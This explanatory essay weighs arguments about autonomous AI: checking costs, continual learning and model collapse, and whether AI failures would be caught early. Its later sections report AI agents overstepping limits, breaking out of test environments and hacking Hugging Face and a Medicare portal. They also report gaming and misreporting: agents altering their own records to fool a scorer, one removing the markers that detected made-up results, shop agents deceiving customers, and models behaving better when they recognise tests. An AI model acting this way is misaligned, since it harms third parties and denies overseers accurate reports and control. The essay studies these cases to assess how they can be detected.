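No program can check persuasiveness the way Lean checks a proof, but researchers can measure its effects on people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. But rewarding models for persuasiveness is dangerous. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that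 the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Laboratory experiments can test an AI's scientific work, but they are slow. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. An experiment can show whether an enzyme works, but not how much of the idea came from the model. Until that is clear, the case is poor evidence for or against the plausibility of general autonomous AI.

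### Whether checking gets cheaper

The cost of checking answers is falling for many tasks. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 tasks with 16 answers each. If an expert charging $100 an hour needs half an hour per answer, marking every answer once costs $8 million. A model judge at one cent per answer costs $1,600. The developer can then pay experts to mark a small sample and look for answers that fool the judge.

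Mathematical results have become easier to check within a year. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described its attempts at ten research problems as hard to verify without expert review. By August, an OpenAI model was formalising its own solutions to ten open problems, according to a company statement quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the Navier–Stokes solution took about 88 hours to produce and another 17 to formalise and verify. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the right one, but that takes far less work than checking a long proof line by line.

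Some other kinds of work will remain hard to check even with better judges. A company that adopts a ten-year strategy has to wait ten years to learn whether it worked, and can't go back and try 15 alternatives from the same starting point. In a dispute over a school curriculum, people may disagree about what a good result would be. A developer can train a model on experts' predictions of the outcome, but the reward then contains the experts' mistakes, and RL will train the model to exploit them. For such work, the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining and on whatever carries over from tasks with quicker and clearer results. The narrowness claim is strongest here, but nobody has measured how much human work is like this.

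## How systems that keep learning break down

A system has to learn a kind of work on the job if nobody can collect examples of it in advance. Today's language models mostly can't do this in a lasting way, because developers freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. *Continual learning* means learning from new experience after deployment without losing old skills. Critics argue that general autonomous AI needs continual learning, and that neural networks break down when trained this way.

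### New and learnable

Superintelligence seems to require something more, because it would have to discover things that nobody knows. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* calls a system open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable to an observer. Suppose an observer has watched the system until time $t$ and predicts what it will produce at a later time $T$, with an expected error of $\ell(t,T)$. The output is novel if, for every $t$ and $T$, there is a still later time $T'$ at which

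$$\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T),$$

so that something harder to predict is always on its way. It is learnable if watching for longer, until some $t'$ between $t$ and $T$, makes the prediction better:

$$\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T).$$

A television showing static isn't open-ended, because it offers nothing new once a viewer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that jumps between random channels isn't open-ended either, because it keeps surprising the viewer but the earlier channels don't help predict the next. A program that designs better and better aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for an alien who already knows them all.

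By this definition, AlphaGo's training was open-ended for human players, though only in Go. A language model trained on a fixed body of text is not open-ended, because an observer who had learned that text would eventually stop being surprised by the model's output. The paper acknowledges that this argument is weaker if the model is retrained on new data, or if it gets new material in its prompt along with an outside check on its ideas. It concludes that a superintelligence would have to run experiments to collect its own evidence, since people seldom record the process of discovery well enough for a model to learn it from existing records.

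That is a good argument about superintelligence, but general autonomous AI doesn't have to do as much. For example, an accountant has to learn how a new client keeps its books but doesn't have to keep surprising other accountants.

### New skills that overwrite old ones

A neural network stores its skills in shared parameters, so training it on a new task can make it worse at earlier ones. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and a model with two parameters is enough to show it. Let the model's answer be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The first task is to answer 1 when the input is $(1,0)$, and training sets the parameters to $(1,0)$. The second task is to answer 0 when the input is $(1,1)$. The model initially answers 1, so training lowers both parameters equally, because both inputs are 1, until they reach $(0.5,-0.5)$. The model now gets the second task right, but its answer to the first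 has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since parameters of $(1,-1)$ would have solved both, and training that alternated between the two examples would have found them. It forgot the first task because the second example contained no information about the first.

The usual remedy is therefore to keep some old examples and mix them in with the new ones. OpenAI Five's practice games against its own older versions had a similar effect. Developers can also penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, or freeze the model and train a small add-on for each new skill. But replaying old examples takes computation, and a company may not be allowed to keep its customers' data. Add-ons protect the original model but keep the new skills separate.

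### Networks that stop being able to learn

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which is a separate problem from forgetting old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They drew pairs from 1,000 classes of object, which allows about half a million different tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained the network on 1,200 images for one pair, tested it on 200 others and moved on to the next pair. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

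On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Changing the size of the training steps affected when the decline began but didn't prevent it. Many units had gone dormant or come to duplicate one another, which left the networks less variety to draw on when learning new tasks.

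RL failed more severely. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO, a standard RL algorithm that developers have also used to train language models. The robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, even though its environment had not changed.

Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets a few little-used units as training goes on. It estimates a unit's usefulness from a running average of

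$$|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ is the strength of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer. A unit that scores low gets new random incoming connections, while its outgoing connections start at zero so that the reset doesn't disturb what the network already computes. In one experiment this replaced a single unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates. The networks kept their ability to learn, apparently indefinitely. Simply penalising large parameters also worked on the photographs, for at least 5,000 tasks.

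So this breakdown is real but not inherent in neural networks, as the researchers say. It is harder to tell how much it matters for language models, because a systematic study of large ones would have cost too much. In another of their tests, large networks suffered less than small ones, and the researchers note that the loss may not appear at all over a small number of tasks. Their test of the remedy on a growing set of classes doesn't show that it prevents forgetting, because they kept training on the old classes.

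### Training on one's own output

A system that keeps learning may also end up learning from its own output, either because its developers intend it or because the web fills with text that models wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can lead to *model collapse*. The model first loses rare cases, and later its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

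The main cause is sampling. If an event has a probability of one in a million and a model produces 100,000 examples, they probably won't include the event, in which case the next model can't learn it. Errors also build up when a model is too simple for its data or when training fits it badly.

The clearest case uses a bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 numbers from that one, and so on. The usual fit takes the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean sits a little closer to the sample than the true mean does, so each fit comes out slightly too narrow, and with $n$ samples

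$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{k+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_k.$$

After 100 generations with $n=100$, the average variance is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of the original. A typical run keeps only about 13%. The average is higher because a few runs keep much more.

Correcting the bias in the fit only delays the collapse. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the average variance across runs constant, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. The average stays constant only because a shrinking share of runs has an enormous variance. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run has only about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations. The mean also drifts, so the final model puts nearly all its probability near a wrong value.

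These proofs also show how slow collapse can be. The standard deviation takes roughly $n$ generations to vanish, and $n$ can be very large because developers train on trillions of tokens. Suresh and colleagues show that a word that occurs $\lambda$ times in the original text survives $k$ generations with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. A word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 generations. For a word that occurs once, the guaranteed probability is only about 1%, so models risk losing obscure knowledge long before they risk losing ordinary competence.

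Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something translated into over 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

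### Keeping the old data

That last result suggests a remedy, which Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested fully in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the loss rose with every round. When they added the output to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger amount of text doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large datasets of purely synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly.

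They could prove the difference for linear regression. In both cases the error after $n$ generations is a constant times a sum:

$$\text{replace: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} 1 = n \qquad\qquad \text{keep: } \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

The noise from generation $i$ affects only a share $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so its contribution to the squared error is scaled by $1/i^2$. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times its initial size if each generation's data replaces the earlier data, but only 1.63 times if the earlier data is kept.

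Keeping old data does not fully solve the problem. In their tests on pictures of faces, error still rose slowly, and the model stopped drawing details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories, so even the "real" text was less varied than human writing. Another option is to enlarge the dataset each generation. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that if the sample doubles every time, the expected squared error in an estimated mean never exceeds twice its first value, even without any real data after the first round. But repeatedly doubling a dataset that already contains trillions of tokens would soon become prohibitively expensive.

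*Context Collapse* (2026), however, cites a proof of "strong" model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small proportion can be enough. These findings are compatible with Gerstgrasser's result, because error can stay bounded over the generations and still be higher than it would be with real data alone.

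Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. (Schaeffer and one of his three co-authors, Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on Gerstgrasser's paper, so the two papers aren't fully independent.) They argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly assume that developers delete all their old data after each round, which no sensible developer does. But they think the loss of rare cases is a real threat. A critic who uses model collapse to argue against general autonomous AI should probably rely on that threat, since a system needs the rare cases when it does unfamiliar work.

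All these experiments feed a model's output back into training without checking its quality. AlphaZero also trained on its own games, but it got much stronger because the rules of chess and Go determined who had won. Such a check adds information that the model didn't produce, so collapse is mainly a danger where output is hard to check.

### Searches that run out of room

Some systems are designed to keep improving by inventing their own problems. POET, a program from 2019, trains a population of simulated walkers, each paired with an obstacle course. It makes small random changes to the courses and keeps those that are challenging and different from the rest. Occasionally it moves a walker to another course. This lets walkers solve courses they couldn't learn by training on those courses alone, because skills learned on one course can help with another.

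But POET must eventually stall, as *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* points out, because its designers fixed the set of features a course can have. Once the walkers can cross every possible terrain, POET can't create new challenges for them. DeepMind's AdA had 25 billion task variants available for training, but novelty still began to level off after about a month. A larger network and more tasks both helped it generalise further, so the plateau reflects the size of that world and that agent.

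Language models can instead search the far larger space of computer programs. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, a scoring function runs each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, whereas applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. It also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres. People chose both problems and wrote the functions that scored the answers.

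The Darwin Gödel Machine, published the same year by researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, edits its own code. It keeps an archive of coding agents, including some weaker ones that may lead to better ones later, and lets them rewrite their tools and procedures. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed frozen, and people had built the benchmark. In a side experiment that rewarded agents for not making up test results, one agent removed the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results.

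POET and AdA ran out of tasks, while AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine depend on a score that somebody has to supply. The force of the objection to these newer systems therefore depends on how widely results can be checked. AlphaEvolve shows that much can be done where results can be checked, but it gives little reason to think that such systems can do without those checks.

### Agents left running

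Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of a system that failed publicly by learning from people. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of these messages only repeated what users told it to say. Tay shows that people can corrupt a system that learns from them, but one day of coordinated abuse is weak evidence about whether continual learning can work with filtered data.

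Current agents can drift even though their parameters never change. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes below cost, let staff talk it into discounts and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. For about a day, it also claimed to be a person who could make deliveries in a blue blazer. The shop lost money. In a second phase, reported that December, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly made a profit, although people could still persuade them to make bad deals.

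Andon Labs' Vending-Bench turns the same job into a simulation, in which a model has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. In the original tests in early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than the human who tried it. But every model failed badly in some runs. In one, Claude wrongly concluded that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures didn't coincide with the models' memory filling up, so a larger memory alone wouldn't have prevented them.

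The second version of the test lasts a simulated year and starts with $500. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Some of Claude's profit came from dishonesty, such as promising a refund and not paying it. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, far more than either model made. Still, the rapid gains are evidence against the view that long runs must end in breakdown. The gains came from better models and tools, and nothing the models learned during a run outlasted the prompt.

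### Whether learning on the job can be replaced

Developers already have a crude substitute for continual learning. Dohare and colleagues note that the most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train another from scratch on all the data, old and new. This avoids both forgetting and loss of plasticity, but it costs millions of dollars each time for a large language model. Retraining works for changes that affect everyone, like a new tax law, but is far too expensive for teaching a model one manager's preferences.

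For those, a model can use its prompt and external memory. An agent can keep notes, search old records or build up tools. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, writes programs for new skills, checks that they work and stores them in a library for later, all without changing its parameters. In mid-2025, Patel and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed whether this is enough, and Mowshowitz replied at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*.

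Patel tried to use language models for his podcast work and rated them five out of ten at simple tasks that should have suited them. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compared current models to saxophone students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play from those instructions alone. Patel thought no instructions would be good enough for this to work. He also saw a coding model undo an improvement it had reached over a long session, because the automatic summary of the session left out the reason for the improvement.

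Mowshowitz agreed that continual learning was unsolved but thought many of these problems came from not trying hard enough. He suggested that Patel could give the model edited examples at the start of every session, and that the coding model could record its reasons in code comments. Unlike a saxophone student, a model can consult millions of words of notes, write new tools and repeat an attempt from exactly the same state. He also said that employers spend years training people, while hardly anyone had put comparable effort into adapting a model to one job.

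Mowshowitz is convincing about preferences and facts, which people can mostly write down. Patel's complaint about summaries shows that a memory's usefulness depends on what is chosen for storage, and his example is still persuasive for skills that people can't put into words. It's unclear how much work depends on such skills. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that for most useful tasks something other than learning on the job was holding models back. He thought they were often just confused when doing software engineering, for instance.

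Greenblatt also disputed Patel's view that RL can't resemble human learning. He argued that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that a model could do the same through RL on feedback and on its own judgment of the result. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and need more examples, but he saw both as shrinking differences of degree.

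Some newer methods do update a model's parameters after its main training. In SEAL, which researchers at MIT presented in 2025, a model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them. After RL had improved its note-writing, the model answered 47% of questions about a passage correctly without seeing the text again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. But when it learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) addresses this problem by using a model that sees a demonstration as the teacher for a copy that doesn't, and training the copy on its own attempts. Because the copy stays close to what it would have written anyway, it loses less of what it knew.

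In 2025 the coding company Cursor described updating the model that suggests a programmer's next edit several times a day, using RL on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. This is learning after deployment on a commercial scale, but it covers one narrow skill that can be scored immediately, and every user gets the same model. The system doesn't yet learn a particular job over months.

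Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn the details and preferences of a job as well as a person does. Mowshowitz leaned toward an earlier date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expected frequent fine-tuning on workplace data to turn gradually into true continual learning. He gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, mainly because he expected AI to be doing much of the research by then.

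## Whether failures would be seen before they did harm

Tay's abusive messages and Claude's unprofitable shop embarrassed the companies behind them, but neither did much harm, and people noticed both quickly. Some critics expect this pattern to hold generally. They argue that an autonomous learner will be clumsy before it is capable, so developers will notice its faults while the stakes are low and correct them.

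### The case for early warning

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave one reason to expect early warning. He argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to learn to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes very complicated to maintain. Other writers turned this into a prediction called the *sordid stumble*: a system with bad values will lie badly at first, and people will catch it before it becomes good enough at deception to hide its values. A related hope is that early systems will attempt something harmful and fail, and that these "warning shots" will persuade people to take precautions.

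A simple calculation makes the claim look strong. Suppose a system fails 50 times on its way to becoming dangerous, and people have a 10% chance of noticing each failure, independently of the others. The probability that they miss all 50 is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005,$$

or 0.5%. Even rather careless observers would almost certainly get a warning.

But the warning also has to come early enough, so the claim depends heavily on the order in which failures come. On average, the first failure that people notice is about the tenth. If one of the 50 is serious, and it is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence, there is a 20% chance that it comes before people have noticed any other. If the serious one always comes last, that chance is only 0.6%.

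The chance of missing every failure also depends on whether each one is noticed independently of the others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer's monitoring can't detect this kind of failure at all, and that otherwise people notice each failure with a probability of 12.5%. The average chance of noticing a failure is still 10%, but the probability of missing all 50 rises from 0.5% to 20%. It would stay at 20% even with thousands of failures, because monitoring that can't detect this kind of failure would miss all of them.

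The calculation also assumes that someone is watching for failures and will act on what they see. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that a competent civilisation would catch and contain many dangerous systems that ours might not. In one of its examples, a government tells an AI company to switch off its safety filters because they are hurting the country's industry. In such a case, even obvious warning signs might make no difference.

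### Correcting only what shows

Even when developers act, their corrections may remove the visible faults and leave the rest. Suppose a system has 100 faults. Each round of testing has a 50% chance of revealing each of 80 faults, but only a 1% chance of revealing each of the other 20. Developers fix everything they find. In the first round they find about 40 faults. After ten rounds, they find only about one more fault every five rounds, so the system looks almost perfect. But about 18 faults remain, nearly all of the kind that tests rarely reveal.

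Selection can produce behaviour that looks like hiding. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) describes an experiment on digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenter tested how fast the organisms replicated, and they evolved to "play dead" during the test and replicate quickly again afterwards. The organisms had no intentions and almost no intelligence. Those that happened to slow down under test conditions survived, so the trait spread.

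Language models have faults that users can see but developers haven't managed to remove. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described models that oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. These faults mostly occur on large or difficult tasks whose results aren't easy to check, as one would expect if training removes faults only where they can be detected.

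### The treacherous turn

Bostrom disputes the early-warning argument because he thinks a capable system may have a reason to behave well until it is strong. In what he calls a *treacherous turn*, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and increasingly as it gets smarter, then pursues its own goals without warning once it is too strong for people to stop. Good behaviour during development would then be poor evidence of how the system will behave later.

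*Treacherous Turn*, a LessWrong reference page, explains why an agent could cooperate while it is weak. If it can't take what it wants by force, it does better by trading with others. It also has a reason to seem friendly while its operators can still shut it down or change its goals. Both reasons disappear once the agent is capable enough.

A failure can go unseen even without deception. While its options are limited, a system whose goal is to make people smile may do best by being useful to them. It would cooperate sincerely until it could produce smiles in some worse way, so before then there would be no deception to detect.

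A system could also skip the stage of clumsy lying. Suppose a company trains a news feed to select stories that readers will label as unbiased. Readers have biases of their own, so training rewards the appearance of fairness from the start. The feed can get steadily better at manipulating its readers without first behaving honestly and then switching to bad lies. Goertzel's argument that faking values is harder than having them depends on training rewarding the values themselves, but often training can reward only what a rater sees.

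Even if a treacherous turn is possible, good behaviour can count as evidence that a system is safe. How much it counts depends on whether the system can tell when people are testing it. Critics usually object that the idea of a treacherous turn makes the danger impossible to disprove, because bad behaviour confirms it and good behaviour is what a deceptive system would display. This is a fair complaint against anyone who treats good behaviour as a sign of danger.

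Suppose a safe system passes every test, while an unsafe one fails 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and none of those it does. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, then 50 passes in a row multiply the odds that the system is safe by

$$\frac{1}{\left(1-0.1\,(1-a)\right)^{50}}.$$

This factor is about 194 if the system never recognises a test, but 1.3 if it recognises 95% of them, in which case the developer has learned almost nothing from the testing.

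### Models that recognise tests

Current models sometimes recognise tests. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* with OpenAI. The share of cases in which models showed awareness of being evaluated ranged from 2% to 20.6%. At 20.6%, the factor in the example above is still about 63, so 50 clean tests would be strong evidence. The true share could be higher, though, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

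The same work tried to train models out of *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The training reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated, so the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from better recognition of tests. The experiment illustrates the problem with correcting only visible faults, because nobody could tell exactly how much the training had reduced covert actions outside tests.

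These results don't show that any model was hiding an intention to harm people. A model may behave better in an apparent test simply because its training contained many tests and rewarded good behaviour in them. Either explanation weakens the early-warning argument, because if models behave better when they appear to be tested, developers will see fewer failures than users will.

### What people noticed in 2026

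In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke out of the environments where companies were training or testing them, and some got into other organisations' systems. These incidents are the best evidence so far on how quickly people notice such failures.

| Incident | Date of the act | Date found | Date made public | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
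| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | By 24 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| Trajectory Labs' agents on Epoch AI's website | 20 October | October | By 16 November | Epoch AI |

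#### Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, according to the company's technical report. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Another alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. This time OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found.

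It restarted the evaluations on 7 July. By the next day agents had found a new way to leave each other messages, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

People at OpenAI noticed related failures three times within six weeks, and the serious one still happened. Nobody stopped the agents after the first two sightings, and the repairs after the third closed one route but left the behaviour that had produced it. The agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was in use, and the incident responders hadn't understood what the messages meant. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

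Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found stolen credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same break-in.

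The incident also shows why failures aren't independent. METR and Redwood Research examined the records and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds were using it. Anyone who expected many small, separate failures before a large one would have had very little time to react.

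The agents also concealed some of what they did. They had found a way to produce answers to the evaluation's problems without solving them, and judged that the automated scorer might mark this as cheating. They altered records of their own actions, and carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. This was reward hacking, not a treacherous turn, because the agents were trying to get a test result rather than lasting power. Investigators could still read the agents' reasoning afterwards. But the agents began hiding evidence well before they were capable of resisting shutdown, and OpenAI didn't detect it at the time. That counts against the assumption that early attempts at concealment will be easy to spot.

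The attack also took skill. The early-warning argument fails to distinguish errors of skill from errors of restraint. As a system improves, it makes fewer errors of skill, such as misplacing a decimal point, but its errors of restraint, such as using someone else's credentials, can do more damage. The July agents lacked restraint, but they were skilled enough for hundreds of them to cooperate for days on a plan that no person had given them. That is also hard to reconcile with the view that autonomous systems are implausible.

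One finding does support that critic's optimism about detection. OpenAI hadn't switched on the automatic review system from its public products during these tests. When it later ran that system on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

#### The Medicare portal

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal took much longer to find. An OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending got into the portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia) and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of old runs. OpenAI waited another four weeks before emailing Services Australia, which runs the portal. The agency's staff first saw the email the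 next day and took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real. Public reports, including Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), had appeared by 24 September.

OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen personal or patient records, so this failure came while the stakes were fairly low. But the early-warning argument also depends on somebody noticing in time, and the portal's owner hadn't noticed the breach in almost three months. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

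OpenAI found the breach only because Hugging Face prompted it to look. Its review now reaches back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, and that OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations. Developers can evidently find many past failures if they search hard enough, but they were not searching nearly that hard while the failures were happening.

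#### The other incidents

Anthropic's failures lasted for months. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models got into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) describes further unauthorised actions by both companies' agents, also during security evaluations. Meta has reported similar behaviour, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

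On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on internet access and used an outside chatbot. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, alleges that the company detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before people stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegation. If it is accurate, OpenAI had cut the time it took to detect such a failure from days or weeks to minutes, and the remaining delay was in responding. Although two hours is a short time for an investigation, hundreds of agents that can copy one another's discoveries can do a lot in that time.

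The October case has weaker support. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian report based on a BleepingComputer article, the research company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents began probing Epoch AI's website, and Epoch AI noticed. When researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised it as a copy and went back to the real site. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

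### The failures missing from the record

A table of known incidents makes detection look better than it is, because it can't include failures that nobody has found. It also omits many that companies know about. California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. These incidents shouldn't all be counted as successful attacks. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but we can't tell from that total how many were serious.

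Companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them, according to The Standard's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework that commits it to lean towards disclosing incidents even when it isn't sure they matter. In November it announced that Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations would get access to its internal systems. Inc. Russia (2026) notes that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material. These changes should increase the chance that somebody notices a failure, though outsiders will still see only part of what happens.

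OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", while California's attorney general calls it entirely foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both can be right. The attack led to more monitoring, more isolated test environments and a pause in some training, as people who expect early warnings to prompt fixes would predict. But it happened because earlier warnings had prompted too little action.

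### Failures caught before release

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the early-warning argument. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September, because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the scope that its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company gave up a major product launch over a fault that its tests had found in a capable system. If models could already hide such faults completely, the tests would have found nothing.

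Still, a fault caught before release may already have done harm. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in the table all happened during training or evaluation, when the agents often had fewer safeguards than public products do. OpenAI says a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the company's public chatbot. Developers switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, so harm can happen during the tests meant to warn of it.

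### Which faults give warning

The claim that failures would be seen before they did harm holds best for errors of skill that occur often and that somebody has a reason to report. A shop owner notices that the shop is losing money, and a programmer notices that the code doesn't run. Such faults appear early, in minor and harmless forms, and occur whether or not anyone is watching. They also matter least for the argument about superintelligence, because fears of it don't rest on errors such as bad arithmetic.

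The claim has been only partly right for unauthorised actions by agents. Milder versions came first and were in the records, but people found them in time only where they had monitoring in place and treated an alert as a reason to stop. The September run suggests that better monitoring can improve early detection a good deal.

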